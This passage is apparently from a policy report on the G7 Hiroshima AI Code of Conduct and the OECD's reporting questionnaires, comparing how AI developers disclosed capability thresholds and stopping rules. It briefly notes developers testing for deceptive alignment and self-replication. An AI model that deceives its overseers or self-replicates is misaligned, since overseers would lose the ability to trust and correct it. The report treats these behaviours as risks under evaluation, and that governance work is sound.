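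Another reason may be that the idea was still immature. Anderson-Samways and colleagues admired Anthropic's policy but found its thresholds too loose. One tentative threshold for ASL-4 was the point where AI caused as much risk of misuse in a field as all other sources combined. The researchers cite work that puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about one event in a hundred years. In other industries, the highest tolerated risk of an accident that kills at least a thousand people ranges from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. Even by the most lenient of these figures, Anthropic's threshold would have been about a hundred times too high.

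A G7 official who read the policy closely could reasonably have hesitated to endorse such numbers. That is a weaker reason to reject the method. Anderson-Samways and colleagues themselves recommended that other companies adopt Anthropic's commitment to pause, and they wanted a government or industry body to standardise the thresholds eventually. The G7 also added two risks and three whole actions to the July text, so it could add material when it wanted to.

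### Who drafted the Code

The American and European governments both presented the Code as a continuation of their own work. The European account starts earlier, on 31 May 2023, when Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, announced after meeting American officials that the two sides would draft a voluntary code for AI companies. Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reports that they planned to present it to the G7 leaders as a joint proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) traces its work on the Code to that announcement.

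In the American account, the Code grew out of the companies' commitments. In the July text, the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Blinken and Raimondo wrote the following week that the United States would use the Hiroshima process to "expand and internationalise these commitments". In May 2024, the US State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) claimed that the United States had done so.

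The wording supports the American account for the passages on risk and security, but it does not rule out a European contribution. The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023) reported that Vestager mentioned watermarking and external audits as possible elements of the code. Both the Code and the White House commitments include watermarking and independent external testing, so their presence in the Code does not show which side proposed them. The EU-US draft could also have influenced both texts if it was far enough along by July.

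The formal drafting took place in a G7 working group, which the leaders had told to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) lists Yoichi Iida, an official at Japan's communications ministry, as chair of both the Hiroshima working group and the OECD's committee on digital policy. His two roles may help explain why the Code refers to so many OECD texts. Ministers met online on 7 September and informally in Kyoto on 9 October, when the G7 also met with outside stakeholders there.

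According to the European Commission, a stakeholder survey informed the Guiding Principles, which the G7 then used as the basis for the Code. The public therefore seems to have had more opportunity to comment on the short principles than on the detailed Code. The Japanese timetable places a further round of public comments, and outreach to countries outside the G7, after the leaders published the Code. Those comments fed into the later principles for all AI actors.

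### How much the matching words prove

A run of 27 identical words is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it doesn't show who copied whom. The dates and the officials' statements mostly answer that question. The White House text came first, and American officials said beforehand that they would take it to the G7 and afterwards that they had. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by Inflection, one of the original signatories, also presents the Code as building on the July commitments and making them apply globally. Inflection had an interest in that outcome, because an international code close to what it had already signed would require it to change little.

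This does not show that AI developers wrote these passages. The July text was an agreement between companies and a government, and the published version does not show who proposed which sentence. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* contains the same list of risks, which shows that OpenAI adopted the wording, but not that it wrote it. The American government had its own reasons to ask for tests covering weapons and cyberattacks, and it consulted other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*).

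There is even less evidence that companies helped draft the Code itself. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a March 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the Code's principles too vague for developers to implement. The paper, which the Japanese government funded, urged the G7 to use working groups and requests for comment to seek extensive input from AI companies on what was technically feasible and what the industry already did. That recommendation would be strange if developers had written the Code.

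## What did the OECD's 2025 questionnaire keep from the Code?

The OECD kept most of the Code's subjects in version 1.0 of the reporting framework but left out the Code's list of seven risks. An organisation could answer all 39 questions without mentioning weapons, cyberattacks or self-replicating models, and none of the questions is about capability thresholds. In the draft it tested in 2024, the OECD had included the whole list and asked organisations how they identified those risks.

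### Who designed the questions

The evidence that AI companies helped design the questionnaire is much stronger than the evidence that they helped draft the Code. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists the 17 members of a task force that informed the design. Fourteen are companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other three are a German AI research centre, a French measurement and testing laboratory, and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management.

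Some of the companies that helped to develop the questionnaire had also promised to answer it. In its press release on the pilot, the OECD (2024) said that it had designed the draft "with input from leading AI developers across G7 countries". When it launched version 1.0, it called some of the largest developers "instrumental" in the pilot. The OECD's *Complete HAIP reporting framework* names eight companies that contributed, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all eight had committed to report in the first round.

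Governments made the final decisions on the questionnaire. A G7 working group oversaw the draft, and its members saw the pilot results on 18 September 2024, according to the G7 Italian Presidency. The G7 then revised the text. The OECD kept the pilot submissions confidential so that participants would be candid, and it published their comments only in aggregate. Leading developers clearly shaped the questionnaire, but the published material does not show who proposed or removed any particular question.

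### What the pilot changed

The pilot probably began on 19 July 2024 and ran until 6 September. The OECD's report on the findings, *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), gives the 19 July date, while the Italian presidency gives 9 July. The 20 participants came from five G7 countries (Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and from Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland. None came from the other two G7 countries, France and Italy, so Mistral AI, a French member of the task force, probably did not take part.

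Participants praised the draft for covering AI governance comprehensively and for following the Code closely. They complained mostly about the effort of filling it in.

| Request | Organisations | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | 39 questions instead of 53 |
| Allow bullet points and links | 13 | A new online form |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 | Brief instructions, but no word limits or sample answers in the Word copy of the form |
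| Explain key terms, such as "unreasonable risks" | 9 | No definition of "unreasonable risks" in the form |
| Align the form with other voluntary schemes | 6 | No question about capability thresholds, which one of those schemes includes |
| Explain how the OECD would use and share answers | 6 | Full publication, with a request to leave out confidential data |

The scheme with thresholds is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. The six organisations wanted alignment mainly to make reporting easier. Their request still gave the OECD a reason to ask about thresholds, but the OECD did not ask about them.

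Some of the merging reduced the number of questions without reducing what they cover. In version 1.0, question 1(e) covers three separate matters: the metrics an organisation uses to evaluate risks, who can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards people who do. An organisation could write at length about its metrics and omit rewards, and few readers would notice.

The G7 and the OECD also removed several things that had tied the pilot draft more closely to the Code and to companies' safety policies. In the draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), there were:

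- the text of each action, printed above the questions about it;
- a question about how the organisation identified "the risks referenced in Action 1 of the Code of Conduct";
- a question about the checkpoints in the AI lifecycle at which it evaluated its systems;
- a field for links to public documents, with "responsible scaling policies" among the examples.

The last item mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is built around capability thresholds. The field seems to have been optional, and the draft had no question specifically about thresholds, but a developer with such a policy would have seen an obvious place to put it.

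No one asked for these cuts in the published feedback. The most likely reason for them is the effort to shorten the form. The draft printed the full text of Action 1 three times, above separate sections on identifying, evaluating and managing risk, so it was an obvious place to cut repetition.

Some changes made the questions more demanding. Version 1.0 replaced the draft's yes-or-no question on whether tests inform an organisation's response to risks with one on how they do. The OECD also added a question about the sources of training data, including human labelling work, a subject the Code barely covers.

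### Seven sections and 39 questions

The pilot draft followed the Code's eleven actions in order. The final version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, groups its questions under seven broader headings, each followed by the numbers of the actions it draws on.

| Section | Questions | Actions cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
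| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment in safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

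All eleven of the Code's actions appear somewhere in the questionnaire's headings. In its instructions, the OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete and describes two types of question: open-ended, and yes-or-no with space for an explanation. The pilot draft also had multiple-choice questions. One let organisations tick whether they used red-teaming, independent external tests or quantitative evaluations, which would have made it easy to count how many used each.

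### Six questions about severe risk

Six of the questions come closest to what a frontier developer would put in its own safety policy.

In Question 1(a), the OECD asks how an organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks". The Code uses "unreasonable" without a definition, and the OECD left the definition to each respondent. This has one advantage over the Code, because a developer has to state publicly how it sorts risks. The answer is also the natural place to describe a capability threshold, but the OECD asks about types of risk rather than levels, so a company can answer by dividing its risks into legal, technical and commercial ones.

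Under question 1(c), organisations describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond the development stage. The OECD took this wording from Action 3 of the Code, which recommends publishing the results of such tests. A developer could describe the size of its red team and how many weeks it spent on the model without saying what result would have kept the model in development. Question 2(b), on how tests inform the response to risks, is closer to an if-then rule. Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, could answer that a doubled success rate among novices requires it to add a filter, but a less committed developer could answer that it passes the results to its engineers.

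The OECD's 2025 questionnaire mentions systemic risks only in question 1(h), which is about working with others to reduce them. The wording is nearly the same as in the Code, where organisations commit to address "these risks, in particular systemic risks", but it omits "these", which refers back to the Code's list of seven risks. The OECD dropped the word in the pilot draft, which still included the list, and did not restore it when it later removed the list.

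Question 2(g)(ii), on model weights, is the most specific of the six. The OECD asks how an organisation limits access to unreleased weights and how it keeps stored weights secure. These details come from Action 6, and a developer would find it hard to answer only in generalities. Companies' frontier safety frameworks usually increase protection as models become more dangerous, but the OECD does not ask whether an organisation does this.

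Under question 4(c), organisations report whether and how they communicate their risk-management policies to "users and/or the public". Under Action 5 of the Code, they are "expected to establish and disclose" such policies. The question is weaker because "no" is an acceptable answer, and because a company that shows its policy only to paying customers can truthfully answer "yes". Either a frontier safety framework or a page of general principles would be suitable to cite in response.

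### Where the seven risks went

The OECD mentions some of the Code's seven risks by name in version 1.0, mostly the ones that concern society and individual rights.

| Risk in the Code | Closest match in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | No mention; "misuse" in 1(b) and 2(h) is the closest |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | No mention |
| Health and safety, including control of physical systems | "Safety" in 3(a) and 6(a), but no mention of physical systems or critical infrastructure |
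| Self-replication and training other models | No mention |
| Bias, discrimination and loss of privacy | Direct questions in 2(d) and 2(f), and further mentions in 3(a) and 6(a) |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights | Human rights in 3(a) and disinformation in 6(a), but no mention of democracy |
| Chain reactions | No mention; "systemic risks" in 1(h) is the closest |

Several questions on the form concern cybersecurity, but they cover only attacks on the organisation, such as theft of its data or model weights. They do not cover the model's offensive cyber capability, which someone could use to attack others. A developer with excellent defences could still release a model that criminals use to find software vulnerabilities.

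METR's comparison showed that companies' own policies have the opposite emphasis. A frontier developer filling in version 1.0 would therefore be asked directly about bias and privacy, but would itself have to raise its main concerns, such as biological weapons.

### Do the risks enter by reference?

A defender of the questionnaire could argue that nothing is missing, because the heading of section 1 cites Action 1, which lists all seven risks. The OECD's stated purpose is to monitor how organisations apply the Code, so it would be strange to read the questions without it. On this view, the OECD only stopped reprinting a long passage and still includes it by reference, as a contract can.

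Contracts usually need an explicit phrase to bring in terms from another document. The pilot draft had one, in its question about "the risks referenced in Action 1". The corresponding question in version 1.0, 1(b), instead gives "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" as examples. These come from Action 2, on monitoring after release, and do not specify which dangers an organisation should look for. The number in the heading shows where the section came from, but it is not an instruction to go through the Code's list of risks.

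The citation still helps a developer that wants to discuss weapons, because it makes section 1 an obvious place to do so. It does much less to expose a developer that would rather avoid the subject. A reader of a published report would need to know the Code well to notice that the answer had skipped four of the Code's seven risks. Even then, the developer could point out that the Code calls for attention to them only "as appropriate". The citation cannot bring in capability thresholds, because the Code does not contain any.

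Another defence is that a question about nuclear or biological weapons would make little sense to a start-up or an auditing firm. This concern is reasonable, since many kinds of organisation use the form. But the *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) from Business at OECD, a group that represents companies at the OECD, describes the framework as "aimed specifically at organizations developing the most advanced AI systems". The question makes most sense for those organisations. The pilot wording would not have burdened the others much, since a small firm could have written in a sentence that its product posed no such risk.

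### Two complete answers to the same question

Suppose that Larkfield is filling in question 1(a). It could write:

> We treat a risk as unreasonable if a model at least doubles the rate at which people without laboratory training can plan a difficult biological procedure, compared with people using only a search engine. We do not release such a model until our red team can no longer get past its filter.

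It could also write:

> We classify AI risks as technical, operational, legal or reputational, and rate each as low, medium or high by likelihood and impact. We treat a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds our risk appetite. We review our classification regularly in line with international best practice.

The first answer specifies a danger, a threshold and a consequence. If Larkfield later reports that its model tripled the novices' success rate, a reader can tell that the model should stay unreleased until the filter holds. The second answer specifies no danger, so no test result would contradict it. It may still be true, since a company can keep a risk register of this kind alongside a detailed policy on biological weapons.

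Both answers would count as complete. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, described the same checks on answers and links when version 1.0 opened. Organisations also had to confirm that their information was accurate and truthful, and Larkfield could do so with either answer.

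The two answers are also hard to compare, although the OECD had promised "comparable information" at the launch. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants in the first round suggested structured response options, drop-down menus and clearer guidance to make reports more consistent. Question 1(a) could have distinguished Larkfield's two answers with a single yes-or-no item on whether the organisation had set a capability level at which it would withhold a model.

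## What did organisations disclose in the first round of reports?

The 25 reports that organisations filed in 2025 vary widely in how much they reveal. OpenAI and Microsoft described capability thresholds and said when they would hold a model back, although the OECD had asked about neither. Anthropic, which published the first policy built on such thresholds, did not mention them in its report and mostly referred readers to its website. Researchers who studied the round found the reports hard to compare, though several participants said writing them had helped their organisations.

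### Who filed and who did not

Japanese organisations filed nine of the 25 reports on the OECD list for 2025, and American organisations filed seven. Canada and Germany had two participants each, while Denmark, India, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one apiece. Nobody filed from France, Italy or the United Kingdom, which are all G7 members. The earliest report, dated eight days after the framework opened, came from MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees. The participants included:

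- large model developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI);
- smaller AI developers, such as AI21 in Israel and Preferred Networks in Japan;
- telecoms operators (NTT, KDDI, SoftBank and TELUS);
- IT and business software companies, such as Fujitsu, NEC, Infosys and Salesforce;
- very small advisory and research firms, such as Data Privacy and AI in Germany;
- Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

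Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and Cohere did not submit reports in 2025, and neither did any Chinese developer. Meta and Mistral AI had belonged to the task force that informed the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 members submitted a report.

METR found that nine companies had capability thresholds in their safety policies, so these companies had the most relevant practice to report. Five of them filed reports: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Magic did not. G42 did not either, but it was ineligible because it is based in the United Arab Emirates.

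CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* names ten firms that pledged to join the first cycle, and all ten filed reports. Amazon's report appeared on 31 October, six months after the OECD's target date.

The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, according to Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions. Readers can infer little about a company's work on severe risks from the length of its report. Fayston's report was 14 pages and Anthropic's was 10. TELUS Digital filed 43 pages, even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

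Organisations also chose what to report on. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about specific models. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) focuses on the company's Nova models, although Amazon builds and uses AI in many of its businesses.

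### How frontier developers classified risk

Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, could answer question 1(a), on classifying risks, with either a capability threshold or a general corporate rating scheme. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains both.

OpenAI begins with its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability, or further develops one that scores "Critical". OpenAI then describes how it sorts risks into types, such as compliance, security and reputational risks, and rates them by likelihood and impact. It compares these ratings with "defined risk thresholds" but doesn't disclose the thresholds. Outsiders can check more of what OpenAI says about the Preparedness Framework, but they have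 to read the framework itself to learn what counts as "High".

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is more explicit about stopping. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft tracks three capabilities:

- significant help with developing and deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- significant help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks;
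- the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research.

Microsoft went beyond the Code's list of risks by including AI research. It may deploy models that pose a low or medium risk in these areas with appropriate safeguards, but high-risk and critical-risk models need further review and mitigation first. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until it can. Microsoft decides what is sufficient, but this is still a stopping rule, which question 1(a) did not require it to disclose.

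Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes a Frontier Safety Framework based on thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Some cover misuse and others cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Google also reports running "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which flags that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

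In its answers on risk and testing, Google refers to a response plan, which can include protecting model weights from theft and filtering harmful requests. Google does not say in these answers that it would withhold a model. Google names self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, child safety and persuasion as examples of what it tests for, but not biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic answers question 1(a) of its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with a single sentence referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a part of the company's website. It refers readers to the hub in 36 of its 39 answers. The other three are a "yes" on the use of incident reports, a short answer on staff training, and a paragraph on how users know they are dealing with an AI system. The Responsible Scaling Policy appears in four answers, all in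 the section on governance rather than the two sections on risk. Someone who read only the report would not learn which dangers the policy covers or that it contains capability thresholds.

| Company | Policy named | Capability thresholds in its answers on risk | Stopping rule in its answers on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | None, only links | None, only links |
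| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alert thresholds | None |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low to critical risk for three tracked capabilities | Pause development and deployment if Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" | No deployment at High, and no further development at Critical, without sufficient safeguards |

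### Descriptions of tests without a pass mark

Developers wrote more about who tested their models than about what results a model needed. In question 1(c), the OECD asked how developers test whether a model is fit to move beyond development. OpenAI gave the example of GPT-4o, which it tested with more than 100 external red-teamers who spoke 45 languages between them. The red-teamers had access to several versions of the model over several months. OpenAI also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including METR and the US and UK AI safety institutes.

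Microsoft described a central red team, independent of its product teams, that tests its highest-risk models and products. The product teams generally test the rest. Google listed several internal and external red teams and said its pre-launch test results help inform launch decisions.

These efforts are substantial, and they give an outsider some idea of how seriously a company takes testing. But none of the three companies said in this answer what test result would keep a model in development. OpenAI and Microsoft came closest to saying so under question 1(a), so their readers have to combine two answers to work out the rule.

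Organisations could also state such a rule in their answers to question 2(b), on how tests inform the response to risks. OpenAI wrote that it prioritises actions by "impact, feasibility, and alignment with risk thresholds". This is weaker than its answer to 1(a), which rules out deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards, however difficult they are to build. OpenAI may also have had ordinary product risks in mind, but it did not separate them out. Google's short answer covered testing and red-teaming but did not mention its alert thresholds.

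The OECD got franker answers to question 1(e), where it asked for caveats about risk metrics. Microsoft acknowledged "numerous limitations" in current evaluations and said that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings. OpenAI warned that a system's behaviour can change over time, so its risk scores may need continued validation. These admissions matter for capability thresholds, because a threshold is only as reliable as the test that shows whether a model has reached it. They also suggest that developers will discuss awkward subjects when the OECD asks about them directly.

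### Published policies and the protection of weights

Question 4(c) was about whether organisations communicate their risk-management policies to users or the public. Anthropic referred readers to the Responsible Scaling Policy through its hub. OpenAI said it publishes policies such as the Preparedness Framework "where feasible and appropriate", alongside system cards, which are reports on particular models.

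Anthropic wrote out only a few of its answers in full, including the one on training. It reported that all new staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join, and that they get regular updates at company meetings. The disclosure is modest, but it covers how the company uses the policy as well as what the policy contains.

OpenAI reported that it treats unreleased model weights as "core intellectual property" and gives access only to people whose roles require it. Both points match its White House commitments of July 2023 and are stricter than the Code, in which the G7 had softened the promise on weights.

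### Three studies of the first round

In September 2025, the OECD published its own analysis, Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, which drew preliminary findings from 20 submissions. (The OECD later wrote that the analysis covered 25 reports, but organisations filed five of those after September.) According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, which summarises the findings, organisations that develop highly capable models use capability thresholds to trigger additional safeguards. Larger technology firms also tended to have more advanced evaluation methods and focus more on systemic risks.

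The analysis also found that companies selling to consumers often published reports on their models, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some of the larger ones were trying out technical labels such as watermarks.

All of this evidence came from the organisations' own descriptions, which the OECD had not verified. The OECD (2025) nevertheless announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure", although the reports show only that developers claim to be doing so. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the regulatory news service MLex, emphasises how widely the answers varied, partly because the questionnaire was so unstructured. Hersey also notes that organisations often cited EU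 legislation as an influence on their AI governance.

Bogen and colleagues, who work at or with Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, published a broader study in January 2026. They read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people from civil society, major developers and deployers, and the group that designed the framework. Unlike the OECD, they also sought out organisations that had not submitted a report. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

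The survey is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is. The study team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study is still quite critical of how large developers reported.

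University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, then held a consultation meeting. Four of the organisations were American firms, and most of the others were Japanese companies. According to Bogen and colleagues' summary of the results, participants had varied reasons for reporting and worried about the trade-off between flexible questions and standardised answers. They also objected to the researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports. Like the OECD's analysis, the interviews covered only organisations that had chosen to take part and managed to finish.

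### What telecoms operators and smaller firms reported

Japan's many participants included the telecoms operators NTT, KDDI and SoftBank, and IT companies such as Fujitsu and NEC. Bogen and colleagues found that telecoms operators and IT services firms had commonly added AI to their existing corporate risk management, with ethics committees, security protocols, legal review and compliance with national rules. Their reports were methodical but contained little about problems specific to AI, such as the risks of frontier models.

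The contrast with Microsoft partly reflects their different businesses. A telecoms operator that mainly uses other companies' models has less reason to test whether they could help someone build a weapon. It could still apply the if-then method to its own risks, for example by stating the error rate at which it would withdraw a customer-service chatbot. Bogen and colleagues describe no such rule among these firms. They describe committees and procedures, which show who reviews a system but not what finding would lead the reviewers to reject it.

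Smaller developers often gave detailed answers about testing and said less about governance, possibly because they had fewer staff and less formal procedures. Some used the report partly as advertising. Others had trouble answering. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know how the developer chose its training data, and a consultancy may have no model to discuss. Data Privacy and AI, for example, wrote about the advice it gives to clients.

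Even the detailed reports were hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly distinguish their current practices from those they were planning or piloting. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the wording of the OECD's questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something.

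### Why closely watched companies may write less

About a third of the 24 reports linked extensively to outside documents. Bogen and colleagues distinguish organisations that used links to add detail from those that used them in place of an answer. Large firms with many public documents tended to link heavily, while smaller organisations with less published material wrote more of their answers directly in the report.

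This led the researchers to the finding, which they call paradoxical, that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in the questionnaire than other organisations, even though they have the staff and expertise to give more. These companies have already written policies, system cards and web pages for regulators, customers and journalists, and can direct readers to them. This also lets a company choose the documents that represent it and their wording.

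Anthropic fits this description well, but Microsoft is just as closely watched and filed the longest report. With only 24 reports, it is hard to tell whether scrutiny makes companies write less or whether companies link more because they have more to link to. The second explanation seems enough to account for most of the pattern.

Linking to a single authoritative policy also makes contradictions less likely than restating it in several summaries. Some organisations in the pilot had asked the OECD to allow links, and Anthropic used the questionnaire that way. Readers who follow its links to the Responsible Scaling Policy can find the thresholds, which are missing from OpenAI's and Microsoft's short summaries.

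The disadvantage is that a linked page can change. Suppose that Larkfield answers question 1(a) with a link to its policy, under which it will not release a model that doubles novices' success rate unless the model has a working filter. A year later Larkfield raises the threshold from double to triple and updates the page. The old report now links to the new policy, and readers cannot tell from the report that Larkfield has loosened its rule. If Larkfield had written the threshold in its answer, the OECD's website would still show the original promise.

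Most links in the PDF that Anthropic (2025) filed lead to the same web page about its voluntary commitments, where readers have to find the relevant section themselves. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* nevertheless described the first 19 reports, including Anthropic's, as providing "detailed information" on the organisations' practices.

A company that writes out its answers may still be reusing text from another document, as Microsoft probably did. Its answer to question 1(a) includes the same introductory paragraph twice, and another answer refers to a "Section 5D" that the questionnaire does not have. Unlike linked material, reused text stays in the report, and Bogen and colleagues recommend copying and pasting from existing sources rather than providing only a link.

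### A public place for frameworks, but no examination of them

Developers could describe a complete frontier safety framework in version 1.0 of the questionnaire. OpenAI used a couple of sentences to connect capability levels to safeguards and to a rule about stopping. The OECD's analysis then reported the use of thresholds among developers of highly capable models. The questionnaire therefore gave the idea some publicity among governments and other companies, even though the OECD had not asked about it.

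Each developer chose whether to disclose its thresholds. OpenAI included them in its report and Anthropic did not, but both reports counted as complete.

The OECD also did not follow up on the frameworks that companies mentioned. A reader would need to know what ability counts as "High", whether any current model has reached it, and whether the required safeguards worked when tested. In their answers about classifying risks, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said which of their models had reached a high level. Each company also has its own scale, so OpenAI's "High" and Microsoft's "high" may not describe the same degree of danger.

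This limits how far the reports can spread the practice. A smaller developer could learn from Microsoft's report that a policy should list the capabilities it tracks and include a rule about pausing. To learn how to choose a threshold or test for one, it would have to consult the framework itself. If Microsoft later released a model with a serious unmitigated risk, a reader could quote its promise to pause, but would need evidence from elsewhere to show that the company had released such a model.

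### The benefits that participants reported

The clearest benefits were internal. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified people's roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Some also used the process to compare themselves with other organisations. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, similarly emphasises participants' gains in coordination and internal capacity.

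Bogen and colleagues add that writing a report can help an organisation find gaps and bring scattered policies together. Firms with less developed procedures can use the questions as a list of things to improve. Firms with established procedures may benefit more from having a reason to get their departments to agree on how to describe what they do.

These benefits are plausible, especially because answering all 39 questions requires information from several departments. They could matter for frontier safety too, since a stopping rule helps little if nobody knows who has the authority to stop a release. But the evidence comes from participants' own accounts. Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents whether completing the report had encouraged internal policy changes, but their published findings do not include the number who answered yes.

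Organisations also had external reasons to take part. According to the OECD, some wanted to signal support for international norms, and others to prepare for regulation or reassure clients. A business choosing an AI supplier could use the reports to compare how suppliers test their products or handle incidents. This comparison is harder when one supplier describes a particular model and another its whole company.

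### Recommendations, and the argument about ranking

Participants in the OECD's review asked for annual updates, a shared glossary, and separate sets of questions for developers, deployers and research bodies. Bogen and colleagues made several further recommendations:

- add structured questions and quantitative measures, and publish examples of good answers;
- have organisations disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit, and what they found;
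- separate measures already in use from those still planned;
- consider tying updates to major events, such as a large jump in capability or a serious incident;
- let readers filter reports by the type and size of organisation;
- give companies more reason to take part, for example by counting good reports in their favour in public procurement.

They also suggested seven follow-up points for answers about risk, including who has the authority to make decisions in high-risk situations and whether safety teams are independent of product teams and commercial pressure. The seven do not include a capability threshold. *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI website, comes closer by proposing that the framework could reflect progress in frontier evaluations and safety thresholds.

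Participants were much less keen on having their answers graded. They told the OECD that a ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. This worry is reasonable if the score is crude, because a developer that admitted its filter had failed might rank below one that said only that it followed best practice.

But companies may also resist more comparable reports if these would expose weaknesses relative to their competitors, as Bogen and colleagues point out. Companies with strong practices, however, get less credit when outsiders cannot tell them apart from weaker ones. A ranking could address the worry about honesty by scoring how specific an answer is rather than how good the results are. Larkfield would then gain points for disclosing the failed filter, and a vague answer about best practice would score poorly.

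## What did the 2026 version of the questionnaire change?

In version 2.0 of the reporting framework, the OECD asked about capability thresholds for the first time. It also asked who may approve a release and which safeguards must be in place beforehand. These additions bring the questionnaire much closer to a frontier safety framework than version 1.0 was. However, the OECD put the threshold questions to companies that only use AI as well as to those that train it, and any company without thresholds may describe another process instead.

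### Fewer questions, more boxes

By March 2026 the OECD was inviting organisations to pilot the new version, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). Participants came from seven countries and included companies that train models, build products on them or use those products. Individual experts also gave the OECD comments. The new version launched on 28 May. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process in the texts they adopted at their Évian summit in June.

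The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the seven sections of version 1.0 and their references to the Code's actions. The number of main questions falls from 39 to 31, but most of the 31 have follow-up questions. The larger change is that organisations now usually tick boxes first and then explain, instead of writing in an empty field for nearly every question as they did in version 1.0.

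Researchers and participants had complained that the first reports were hard to compare. The 2026 questionnaire's tick boxes make comparison easier because anyone can now count, for example, how many organisations say they use independent red-teaming. The OECD also invites respondents to give their size, from fewer than ten employees to 250 or more, and to estimate the staff time and money they spend on compliance.

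Each respondent chooses one or more roles:

- A model developer designs, builds and trains AI models.
- An application developer builds a product or service around a model and supplies it to others.
- A deployer puts AI to use, and usually has day-to-day control over it.

For each question, the OECD recommends which roles should answer. It recommends that all three roles answer 21 of the 31 questions, including every question about thresholds. Only one question, on the sources of training data, is for model developers alone.

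The table shows the main changes that concern risk.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | No question | A box in Question 1 and a written answer in Question 1A |
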